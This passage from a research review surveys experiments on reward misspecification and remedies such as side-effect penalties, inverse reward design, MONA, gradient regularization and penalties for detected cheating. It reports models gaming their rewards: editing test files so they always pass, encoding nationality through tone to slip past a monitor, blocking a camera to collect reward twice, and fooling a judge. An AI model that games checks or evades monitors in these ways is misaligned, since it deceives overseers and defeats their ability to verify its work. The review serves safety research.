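Designers can penalize side effects without listing them. *Attainable utility preservation* charges an agent for changing how well it could pursue some other, arbitrary objective. If *R* is the proxy reward and *Q* is how much of the other objective the agent could still achieve after an action, the agent receives

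*R*(action) − λ|*Q*(action) − *Q*(doing nothing)|.

Suppose the agent could score 10 on the other objective if it did nothing, 9.8 after moving a crate and 6 after destroying a structure. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.02 for moving the crate and 0.4 for destroying the structure. Changes that the agent can easily reverse incur small penalties because they leave most future options open.

Early tests used grid worlds with only dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, introduced a much larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. An agent earns reward by building or removing certain patterns, and may destroy fragile green patterns in the process. Wainwright and Eckersley thought penalties for such side effects needed further research before they would work in large, changing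 environments.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then applied the penalty to four SafeLife tasks. To create the other objective, which was almost meaningless, they let an agent explore at random, trained a network to compress each picture of the world into a single number, and used that number as the reward. They measured side effects by how much the final green patterns differed from what would have developed without the agent. The table compares the results with those of an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

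| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Higher | 28 per cent as many |
| Removing patterns | About the same | About three-quarters as many |
| Building among more green cells | Lower | 63 per cent as many |
| Building while new cells appear at random | 11 per cent higher | 39 per cent as many |

Surprisingly, a penalty could raise the reward. Turner and colleagues suspect that, besides restricting the agent, the penalty helped it learn, since the penalized agents improved faster once the penalty began. A restriction need not lower an agent's reward if training would otherwise have left the agent short of the best policy.

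A simpler penalty, applied for every cell that differed from its starting state, led to fewer side effects than attainable utility preservation on the second and third tasks, but the agent earned less reward. On the fourth task, it usually earned none, because the world kept changing and the agent wandered about.

Attainable utility preservation needed more computation, about 8 hours per run on a graphics processor compared with 6. It also needed a well-chosen λ. As the team raised λ, the agent became more cautious and eventually stopped moving. Adding more arbitrary objectives had helped in the grid worlds, but in SafeLife the penalty worked poorly with more than two, and the team couldn't explain why. The main results come from the environments the agents had trained in, and side effects tended to increase when an agent trained on more environments. Turner and colleagues warn that the penalty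 may miss distant effects that don't change the agent's own options.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

The remaining experiments test ways to improve the agent's knowledge of the objective. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) observe that designers write a reward with particular situations in mind. Their method therefore treats the written reward as evidence about the true one, and infers which true rewards would have led a designer to write it.

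In their test, Lavaland, a designer writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target, preferring dirt to grass. The training map contains no lava. The test map is 5 per cent lava, which the true objective penalizes and the designer forgot. The method assumes that a designer with true reward *w* chooses a given proxy with probability proportional to

e^(β × the average value under *w* of the behaviour that the proxy produces on the training map),

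where β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. Because the training map has no lava, a true reward that penalizes lava and one that ignores it predict the same behaviour there. The proxy is therefore no evidence about lava, and the robot remains as uncertain about it as it was at the start.

Uncertainty about the reward does not by itself keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to each square of lava being worth +10 or −10. The average is zero, so a robot that maximizes expected reward drives straight across, as it would if it treated the proxy as the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot sample possible true rewards and choose the route that does best under the worst of them. In the example, the robot counts every square of lava as −10 and goes around.

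Inverse reward design therefore combines both kinds of remedy. It improves the robot's beliefs about the objective and relies on caution to turn those beliefs into safe behaviour. Stuart Armstrong's approach, described earlier, would instead build the caution into the robot's beliefs by having it expect unfamiliar terrain to be harmful on average. But someone would have to supply that expectation, since neither the proxy nor the training map does.

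The results depended on how the robot calculated the worst case. Taking it separately at each step worked better than taking it over a whole route, probably because no single reward function in the sample then had to assign low values to every terrain at once. The worst case also depends on where zero reward is set, so the robot needs a baseline to compare each route with. The best baseline was the average behaviour on the training map, which in effect served as a base policy.

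The researchers counted how often the robot entered lava and compared their method with a robot that optimized the proxy reward literally. Their robot avoided lava reliably when it had a separate indicator for each terrain. It also avoided lava in most runs when the designer had fitted a reward to 50 raw measurements, none of which identified lava. All the methods did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had only dirt, grass and target categories, because it sometimes classified lava as a target.

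A cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. Their method also takes a lot of computation, because it repeatedly solves a planning problem to work out what each reward implies. They expected robots would eventually have to ask their designers about uncertain cases.

In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues had the system ask the designer to choose between reward functions, picking the questions whose answers would be most informative. They report that this substantially outperformed the original inverse reward design method in test environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) instead let designers write a separate reward for each environment, then combined these into one reward that fits all the environments.

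### Asking about behaviour before it happens

A person who judges only what an agent has already done will rarely see the extreme behaviour that a stronger search would find. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) addressed this problem with a method called ReQueST. The method first uses recordings of random behaviour to learn to predict how the environment responds to actions. It then uses those predictions to generate hypothetical sequences of behaviour, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. ReQueST trains several reward models on the labels and repeats the cycle with new sequences.

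Each round contains four kinds of sequence:

- Sequences on which the reward models disagree most, because a label there is likely to change the models.
- Sequences with the highest predicted reward, which would reveal errors that an optimizer would exploit.
- Sequences with the lowest predicted reward, which provide examples of danger.
- Sequences unlike any that the person has already labelled.

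The second kind of remedy, improving the objective, involves looking for errors where they do the most harm. In the 10,000-plan example, an auditor would probably miss the bad plan by checking a hundred at random, but would find it immediately by checking the top-ranked one. ReQueST lets an auditor check that plan without anyone carrying it out.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on recognizing handwritten digits, on a two-dimensional navigation task and on a car racing game. In navigation, the reward model learned to recognize all the unsafe states, and the agent trained on it never entered one. The baselines, adapted from earlier reward-learning methods, didn't learn to recognize any, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time. Across the experiments, ReQueST's final performance was at least twice that of the baselines.

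People have to label every step of each invented sequence, so one round of four ten-step sequences requires 40 labels. In these experiments a program supplied the labels, so the results don't show whether people could judge the invented sequences. Without a realism constraint, the method may produce behaviour that no person could understand, but too strict a constraint may exclude the cases that matter. The predictions also have to be accurate for situations absent from the recordings. Outside a simulator, making those recordings through random behaviour could be dangerous, so Reddy and colleagues suggest recording safe demonstrations by experts.

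Other researchers later used ReQueST as a benchmark. *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (2022) compared a newer method with an adapted version of ReQueST that started from an expert demonstration.

### Helping to build a house that only the person has seen

For years, experiments with assistance games, a later name for games like CIRL, involved fewer than 20 possible objectives. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible objectives. A person and an assistant build a house together in a world based on the game Minecraft, but only the person can see the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block adds 1 point, and each incorrect one subtracts 1.

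A block that is correct with probability *p* has an expected score of 2*p* − 1, so placing it is worthwhile only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. This makes the task hard to learn by trial and error. Because an assistant at first predicts the plan poorly, most of its blocks are wrong, so it learns to build almost nothing. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed in this way. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. One network predicts what the person will do next and which actions will earn reward, and a search uses those predictions to choose the assistant's action.

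The researchers first tested the assistants with a simulated person, using houses that had not appeared in training.

| Assistant | Share of the house completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 per cent | 200 | – |
| PPO, best version | 74.1 per cent | 191 | 7.2 per cent |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8 per cent | 158 | 27.0 per cent |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated person completed more of the house with 21 per cent fewer actions. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions than they did alone. They rated the assistant much more helpful than one trained mainly by imitation, and nearly as helpful as a human expert. The assistant also learned from corrections. After it built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the others at that height.

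The method needs an accurate model of how people act, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that the best model combined imitation of people with planning. They expect the approach to extend to programming assistants and language models, where the hidden objective might be a set of tests that a program should pass.

This experiment is strong evidence that uncertainty over objectives can work even when the number of possible objectives is enormous, which many earlier researchers doubted. It is weaker evidence about misspecification, because the training and test houses come from the same collection and the assistant has good reason to expect the kind of house it will meet. The experiment doesn't test what happens when a player wants something unlike anything in that collection.

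### When the experimenter decides what is true

Two of these studies use the glucose simulator with almost opposite objectives. For Pan and colleagues, the true objective was to keep the cost of treatment low, and the proxy was the patient's health risk. Their larger agents gave more insulin and reduced the risk, but this counted as a failure because the extra insulin cost more than it saved in hospital visits. In the work on correlated proxies, the true objective was the patient's health, and the proxy prioritized saving money on insulin. An agent that spent more on insulin to protect the patient would fail the first test and do well on the second. The size of a measured loss therefore depends on which objective the researchers chose as the true one.

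Researchers also chose the errors, often ones that suited the remedy. Lavaland's designer forgets a terrain missing from the training map, which is the mistake that inverse reward design is meant to handle. SafeLife scores damage to patterns that the agent could have left alone. A designer who misjudged how much dirt is worth compared with grass, or who wanted the green patterns rearranged, would need a different remedy.

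At least one error was an accident. Pan and colleagues set out to study a penalty for shooting in Riverraid, but some agents rewarded for surviving without shooting found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game continued. They could then collect reward without flying anywhere.

Researchers can't write down the true objective for a language model. In their experiment with language models, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model to represent the true objective and a smaller one as the proxy. They left out the usual comparison with an agent trained on the true reward because they had found that enough optimization could exploit the large model too.

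## Experiments on language models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to represent the true objective, two years before Laidlaw and colleagues also used a large reward model this way. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with this "gold" model and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of the labels. They then optimized a language model against each of these proxies and measured how the gold score changed.

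### The rise and fall of the gold score

The team applied optimization pressure through best-of-*n* sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model generates *n* responses and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. This produces a KL divergence of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* from the original model, or 5.9 nats when *n* is 1,000. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself.

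Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence. Measured from its starting level, the gold score followed

*d*(α − β*d*)

with best-of-*n* sampling, and

*d*(α − β ln *d*)

with reinforcement learning. In both formulas α describes the early gains and β describes how quickly they turn into losses. The first curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The second peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and is back at its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The best-of-*n* formula also passed a genuine test. The team chose it using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000.

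Larger proxies could withstand more optimization. With reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every proxy, while β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. If α is 1, a small reduction in β, from 0.30 to 0.25, raises the peak gold score from 3.1 to 5.0 and moves the peak from 106 nats to 403.

More data helped too, but less predictably. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. Above that number, proxies of every size improved with more comparisons. Training on four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference to it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao's team found no explicit law for the amount of data, so developers can predict the benefit of a larger reward model better than that of more comparisons.

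Increasing the language model's size gave a different result from Pan and colleagues' simulators, where larger agents often exploited a proxy that smaller ones did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost identical. The team tested only these two sizes, and warned that its models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately and that the curves might not hold for models that can.

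Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain why the gold score falls, because with such noise it would keep rising with the proxy score. Heavy-tailed error could explain the fall, but Gao and colleagues think the main cause is extremal, meaning that optimization leads to responses unlike those the proxy learned from.

The fall also occurs in training methods that have no separate reward model and instead adjust a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements serve as the true objective. Correcting for the length of responses did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

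Gao's team also found that a KL penalty did not improve the trade-off. At any given divergence, a model trained with the penalty had the same gold score as one trained without it. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, much like stopping early. It also raised the proxy score at each divergence, which widened the gap between apparent and actual quality. The team cautioned that this result might be particularly sensitive to training settings. Their training method also discourages each update from moving far from a recent version of the model. This seemed to cause less overoptimization than a penalty for moving away from the original model, though the team could not explain why.

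### Avoiding steep peaks in the reward

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training should avoid places where the proxy reward changes steeply.

One argument for distrusting narrow peaks in the proxy assumes that similar answers have similar true value. If two nearly identical answers can differ by at most 0.1 in true value but the proxy scores them 2 points apart, at least 1.9 points of that difference must be error. A model that has settled on a narrow peak may therefore be exploiting a mistake, such as a judge giving full marks to wrong answers with odd formatting.

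The gradient measures how fast the reward changes as training adjusts the model's parameters. Gradient regularization adds a penalty proportional to the square of the gradient's length, so training favors regions where the reward is high and small adjustments barely change it. Unlike a KL penalty, it doesn't limit how far the model can move from the base policy, but it still limits the search and leaves the proxy unchanged.

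Ackermann and colleagues first observed the effect with reference resets, in which developers periodically replace the reference model in the KL penalty with the current model. If training reached the optimum at every stage, resets would only weaken the penalty, because the penalty's exponential factors, e^(*U*/β), would multiply from stage to stage, and *i* stages would give the same result as a single penalty of strength β/*i*. But when the team tried weaker penalties on a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, none matched the resets, so the path training took must have mattered. During each stage, the gradient shrank once the reward had stopped rising, and the reward model became more accurate on the responses the language model was then writing.

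The task was to summarize Reddit posts, and a gold reward model compared each summary with a reference summary. Resets raised the win rate against the references from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent for a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, from 68.5 to 76.4 per cent for a Pythia model with 2.8 billion, and from 54.1 to 70.2 per cent for a Qwen 2.5 model with 0.5 billion. For a larger Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the win rate fell slightly, from 82.5 to 82.0 per cent.

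The team then tested explicit gradient regularization on general instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge.

| Win rate by size of Qwen 2.5 model | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No limit | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
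| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

All these runs used early stopping, yet the KL penalty still beat unpenalized training at every size, so the penalty did more here than stop training early. Gradient regularization had its largest advantage when the reward model was weak. With the most accurate of three reward models, resets did slightly better.

A further experiment used school mathematics problems, for which the true score is the share of correct answers. The researchers compared two proxies. One was a rule that checked the final answer and its format, and the other was a small language model that saw the correct answer and graded the response from 1 to 5.

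| Proxy | Model size | Before training | No limit | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Model as judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Model as judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

This is one of the few direct comparisons of the two kinds of remedy. Without a limit, the larger model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell to 1.9 per cent. Keeping the judge but limiting the search restored accuracy to 67.8 per cent. Replacing the judge with the rule and leaving the search unlimited achieved 72.9 per cent, and combining the rule with a limited search achieved 75.7 per cent. The better proxy therefore raised accuracy slightly more than the best limit did, and adding a limit to the better proxy raised it further.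 However, no such rule exists for most tasks.

Whether the KL penalty helped depended on the proxy. It kept the larger model from failing when trained with the unreliable judge, but with the reliable rule, it lowered the smaller model's performance by about 8 percentage points. This fits a trend Ackermann and colleagues describe, in which some developers have dropped the penalty when using rule-based rewards.

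Gradient regularization can miss errors that are broad and smooth. For example, a reward model that slightly overrates every long answer might have no steep peak to avoid. The team acknowledges that its method could even favour such errors, though it did not observe this. The team's theory also assumes that answers vary continuously, but text is discrete.

### Optimizing one step at a time

A model that works in several steps can cheat in a way that no single step reveals, by using an early step to make a later one easier to exploit. To address this, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

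MONA trains each action only on the reward for that action, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning also counts the rewards that follow. This alone would make the agent short-sighted, so an overseer adds a reward for how useful the action looks for the rest of the task. The overseer must judge usefulness without seeing the action's consequences.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but ignored whether they covered enough cases. Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests each earn 1, and the code that follows earns 0.5 against the thorough tests and 1 against the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning compares 1.5 with 2 and favours trivial tests. MONA compares 1 with 1, so it has no reason to favour them. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents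 earned more of the measured reward and the MONA agents did better on thorough tests that the researchers had held back. (The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it.)

A second experiment involved loan applications. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor almost never penalized this. The model's score dropped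 sharply when the researchers changed the nationalities. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationalities did not affect its score.

Both methods received the same rewards in these two experiments, so MONA's advantage came from the limit on optimization. But MONA as a whole uses both kinds of remedy. The one-step limit removes the incentive to prepare an exploit, but also the foresight that a useful agent needs. The overseer's approval restores that foresight by providing information about what people want and expect to work.

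The team separately varied the accuracy of the approval and the number of steps the agent optimized over. They used a small grid world in which an agent is rewarded for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the task after the first box, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and collect the reward twice. With accurate approval, an agent that optimized over a single step did the task properly. With noisier approval, the agent had to optimize over more steps to succeed, so better approval allows a tighter limit on the number of steps. An agent that optimized over too many steps learned to block the camera.

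The approval also has to be independent of results. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers had a separate, fixed model make the decision and used its score as the approval. The trained model began encoding nationality again, because the fixed model responded to the tone.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected output. The method can also keep a model from learning an excellent strategy that looks bad to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts took it for a blunder at first, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. In 2025 the team thought the method unnecessary for existing systems and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

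### Retraining the reward model

Limiting optimization does not correct the reward model's errors. To do that, developers can collect preferences about the optimized model's responses, retrain the reward model and optimize again.

Gao's team predicted how much this would help. If training covers a total distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, and α and β stay the same, the formula for reinforcement learning gains the term β*d* ln *k*. The second round adds 0.69β*d*, the third 0.41β*d* and the fourth 0.29β*d*, so the returns should diminish quickly.

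In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of RLHF on a language model with 410 million parameters. The proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters, and a gold reward model with 7 billion supplied the preferences. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences. The gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four with every method they tested.

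Training each round's reward model on all the preferences collected so far worked best. Using only the latest preferences, or a sample of fixed size, worked somewhat less well. The researchers also tried combining successive reward models by averaging their scores, averaging their parameters or taking the lowest score. With the smaller proxies, these combinations had no clear advantage over the newest reward model alone. With the larger ones, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score worked nearly as well as training on all the preferences.

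The choice of starting point mattered more. Starting every round from the original language model was the most reliable method. Continuing from the latest model didn't allow recovery from earlier overoptimization, and the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. A compromise between the two starting points improved steadily but didn't catch up with the first method.

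This complicates the prediction, which assumed that each round would continue from the last. But the prediction also assumed short rounds, and Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps in each, long enough to do lasting damage. Their best method combines both kinds of remedy. Fresh preferences improve the proxy, and returning to the original model undoes the policy's drift under the previous, worse proxy.

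### Penalizing cheating that someone can detect

When developers know what cheating looks like, they can add a penalty for it. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a task in which they could detect every case of cheating. A model must combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. It can edit both the file for its solution and the file containing the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the arithmetic is right, so a model cheats when it earns the proxy reward without the true reward.

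The researchers collected worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini to use as demonstrations and, following common practice, kept those that passed the test. About 1.2 per cent of these passed by cheating, for example by making the test always succeed. Qwen2.5-7B did not learn to cheat when trained with reinforcement learning alone, but when it was trained on these demonstrations before reinforcement learning, it ended up cheating on 96 per cent of problems.

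The researchers then tried several remedies on this model. All of them held cheating below 20 per cent, but their effects on honest work differed greatly.

| Remedy | Effect on correct solutions |
|---|---|
| Strict instruction not to touch the test | Fell to zero |
| Milder instruction | Settled near 40 per cent |
| Inoculation prompting: telling the model to cheat during training, then removing the instruction | Fell early, then partly recovered |
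| Penalty for each detected case of cheating | Recovered and kept improving |
| Removing cheating demonstrations before training | Reached about 78 per cent, the highest |

The penalty reduced the reward for cheating from 1 to 1 − *p*, with *p* set at 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. An honest attempt that fails earns nothing, so cheating can still earn more on average. Honest work earns more only if it succeeds more than 75 per cent of the time when *p* = 0.25, or more than 25 per cent of the time when *p* = 0.75. As these thresholds suggest, larger penalties reduced cheating more. The effect carried over to ordinary programming problems. On the HumanEval benchmark, cheating among solutions that passed the visible tests fell from 38 to 15 per cent as the penalty increased.

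As written, the penalty formula requires the true reward for every attempt, and a developer who had that could train on it directly. Khalifa and colleagues reply that comparing files is enough, because every way of cheating in this game involves editing something the model should have left alone. On HumanEval, however, a program can cheat by copying the expected outputs of visible tests, which edits nothing, and the team needed another language model to identify such cases. The penalty therefore depends on how well cheating can be detected, as do the audits that Moya and colleagues added to a verifier.

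Removing the bad demonstrations also requires knowing which solutions are correct, but only once, before training begins. It works by improving the base policy, which remedies that limit the search also depend on. If a base policy cheated as often as these demonstrations, a quantilizer with *q* = 1 per cent could cheat every time without exceeding its bound.

### Writing new penalties during training

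On open-ended tasks, developers may not know what cheating looks like until a model does it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) presents Dynalize, a method in which a second language model looks for cheating during training. Every five training steps, this model reads 32 recent responses with their scores, looks for recurring faults in the responses that the reward model scores highly, and may write one new penalty. A third, smaller model checks every response against the current list of penalties and deducts half a point for each one that applies. Dynalize drops a penalty once no response triggers it.

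The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on two tasks. In the first, it acted as a counsellor, and the MindEval benchmark rated its conversations from 1 to 6. In the second, it wrote short stories, which another benchmark scored from 0 to 100.

| Task | Training | Best score | Average over steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 |
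| Stories | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Stories | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Late in training, the counselling model trained with the penalties scored 0.45 points higher than the one trained on the reward model alone. Stopping the second model's training at exactly the right moment would have closed 0.30 points of that gap, but the remaining 0.15 required a better objective. For stories, perfect stopping would have closed 2.9 points of a 4.8-point gap. Both kinds of run already included a KL regularizer at its default setting, and it did not prevent the decline.

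Without the penalties, the models came to overuse certain words. About 60 per cent of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A single "Okay" is harmless, so a judge that reads one reply at a time could easily miss the problem. Dynalize improved the counselling model most on MindEval's scale for natural, unformulaic communication, where it finished 1.14 points ahead. Its lead on the other four scales was between 0.19 and 0.35.

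The team also tested whether it could fix the reward model by adding about 15,000 new training pairs to the original 30,000 or so examples. Each new pair contrasted a highly rated reply that triggered no penalties with one that triggered at least one penalty. When the team trained against the new reward model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell. Most of the bad habits were new, as one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument about patching. The reward model's accuracy on its test set barely changed, from 78.48 to 78.61 per cent, so developers relying on this usual check would have had little idea of how the model would behave under optimization.

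The result doesn't contradict the benefits that Wolf and colleagues found, since they also saw some overoptimization after every round. Their method may also have had an advantage, because they collected fresh preferences each round from a gold model that represented the truth. Baldo's team retrained once, on faults it had already found, and used the old reward model to help choose the good replies.

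Dynalize is itself a form of patching. It seems to work better because it keeps adding penalties as the model changes, 20 in counselling and 15 in story writing. But it can only penalize habits that have already appeared in the model's responses and that the model writing the penalties identifies as faults. The experiments lasted 200 steps, and by the end the counselling score had slipped from its best of 3.92 to 3.80. It is unclear whether new penalties could keep up with much longer training.

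### When models judge the results

Most of these experiments measure "true" quality by another model's judgments. In the gradient regularization study, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and also judged the final answers to general instructions. The win rates therefore measure how well each method matched GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences, including any quirks. Gao's team acknowledged a similar limitation in its own work, where even the gold model's errors count as correct by definition. As an example of what such a set-up leaves out, the team mentions a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to *appear* to grasp a ball.

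Baldo and colleagues used GLM 5.2 both to write the penalties and to serve as their main judge, so it might have rewarded the removal of faults that only it disliked. To reduce this problem, they had two other models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rate the same counselling conversations. The advantage late in training was 0.45 points in GLM 5.2's ratings, and 0.46 and 0.64 in those of the other two. A quirk of one judge is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the three models might still share a preference that patients or clinicians would not.

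The mathematics problems, Countdown, and MONA's programming and loan tasks can be scored exactly. This makes their evidence more reliable, but correctness is unusually easy to define on these tasks. It is hardest to tell reliably whether a remedy worked on tasks such as counselling, where people most need a learned proxy.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Extra computation | Labels or checks | Performance given up |
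|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | A comparison with the reference model | None | About 8 percentage points in one test with a reliable reward |
| Reference resets | Many more training steps | None | Up to 3.6 points of win rate compared with a fixed KL penalty |
| Gradient regularization | About 1 per cent more time per step in one test | None | Slightly worse formatting |
| MONA | Depends on how the overseer works | Approval for each step | Good strategies that the overseer can't foresee |
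| Retraining over several rounds | A new reward model and a new optimization run each round | New preferences each round | Gains from continuing where the last round ended |
| Penalties for known cheating | A check on every attempt | A reliable detector | None apparent in Countdown |
| Filtering demonstrations | One check per demonstration | Known correct answers | None apparent in Countdown |
| Dynalize | A judge for every response, and a larger model every five steps | No new human labels | A lower score from the reward model |

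Gradient regularization adds little to the training time of language models, mainly because most of that time is spent generating responses. In the team's test on mathematics, generating responses took 7.4 seconds per step, while the update that followed took 0.15 seconds with regularization and 0.06 without. The relative slowdown would be larger on a task with very short responses.

The cost of retraining depends on what developers reuse from earlier rounds. Wolf and colleagues collected preferences on 1,000 instructions per round, or 4,000 over four rounds, however they combined the data. Training each reward model on all the preferences collected so far meant processing 10,000 in total (1,000, then 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000), compared with 4,000 when each reward model used only the latest preferences. The labels were nearly free because they came from a gold model, but human labels would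 probably cost more than the computation.

Limiting optimization also requires choosing how strong the limit should be. Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best strength of each limit at every model size, and Khalifa's team tried three sizes of penalty. Choosing among these settings, like tuning the penalties that Laidlaw and colleagues used, requires some way to measure quality independently of the reward used in training.

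## What deployed systems and their developers report

Companies that train and sell language models rarely publish controlled comparisons of remedies, but their technical reports and accounts of failures show which ones they choose. When a model exploits a flawed objective, they mostly change the objective, add checks before release or withdraw the model. They also limit how much a single training step can change a model, though mainly to keep training stable.

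### Dropping the penalty for leaving the base policy

The reinforcement learning method GRPO normally includes a KL penalty for diverging from a frozen copy of the starting model. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removed the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason in long chains of steps can move far from its starting point, which makes the restriction unnecessary. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training models to write very long chains of reasoning, followed *DAPO* in removing it.

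This explains why the penalty would get in the way, but whether training is safe without it depends on the reward. The DAPO team avoided reward models because models trained on them usually learn to exploit them. It instead used a rule that gives a reward of 1 if the final answer to a mathematics problem is right and −1 if it is wrong.

To make the rule accurate, the team also selected or rewrote about 17,000 problems so that every answer is an integer, because a program can misread a correct formula in unfamiliar notation. If the original answer has the form (*a* + √*b*)/*c*, the new problem asks for *a* + *b* + *c*. This rewriting can make the rule accept a few wrong answers. For example, if the right answer is (3 + √5)/2, the sum is 10, but a model that wrongly arrives at (1 + √7)/2 will also answer 10.

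Developers who drop the penalty assume that a verifier can withstand more optimization than a reward model. A reward model becomes less reliable as responses grow less like its training examples, while an answer check makes the same comparison however far the model moves from the base policy. Baldo and colleagues also describe verifiable rewards as sustaining much longer optimization than preference models. That assumption fails if the model can tamper with the check, as in Countdown-Code, or if it drifts towards wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Moya and colleagues showed that this drift may not be visible in the training record.

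DAPO raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, to 50 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for plain GRPO. The team added its changes one at a time.

| Change, in the order the team added it | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| Loosen the cap on how fast a token can become more likely | 38% |
| Penalize overlong answers gradually | 41% |
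| Give every token equal weight | 42% |
| Skip problems the model always or never solves | 50% |

No row isolates the removal of the KL penalty, so the result shows that training without the penalty can work, but not that removing it helped. Two of the changes corrected the reward for long answers, which had punished every answer that ran out of space, even if the reasoning was sound. Together they account for 9 of the 20 points, while loosening a limit accounts for 2. These shares might have differed if the team had added the changes in another order.

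### Limits on each step

The DAPO team kept the cap in the third row but loosened it. In each round, the model writes a batch of responses, and training then adjusts the model. Under the usual form of clipping, once a token has become 20 per cent more likely than at the start of the round, raising its probability further no longer improves the training objective. DAPO raised this cap to 28 per cent because the lower one held back unlikely tokens that might lead to new ways of solving a problem. Under the lower cap, a token with a probability of 1 per cent could rise only to 1.2 per cent, while one at 90 per cent had no effective limit.

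Like a quantilizer, clipping limits the factor by which a probability can grow. But clipping applies the limit relative to the model at the start of each round, rather than to a fixed base policy, so it slows the model's change without limiting the total. If a token's probability can grow by 28 per cent a round, it can rise from 1 per cent to about 52 per cent in 16 rounds.

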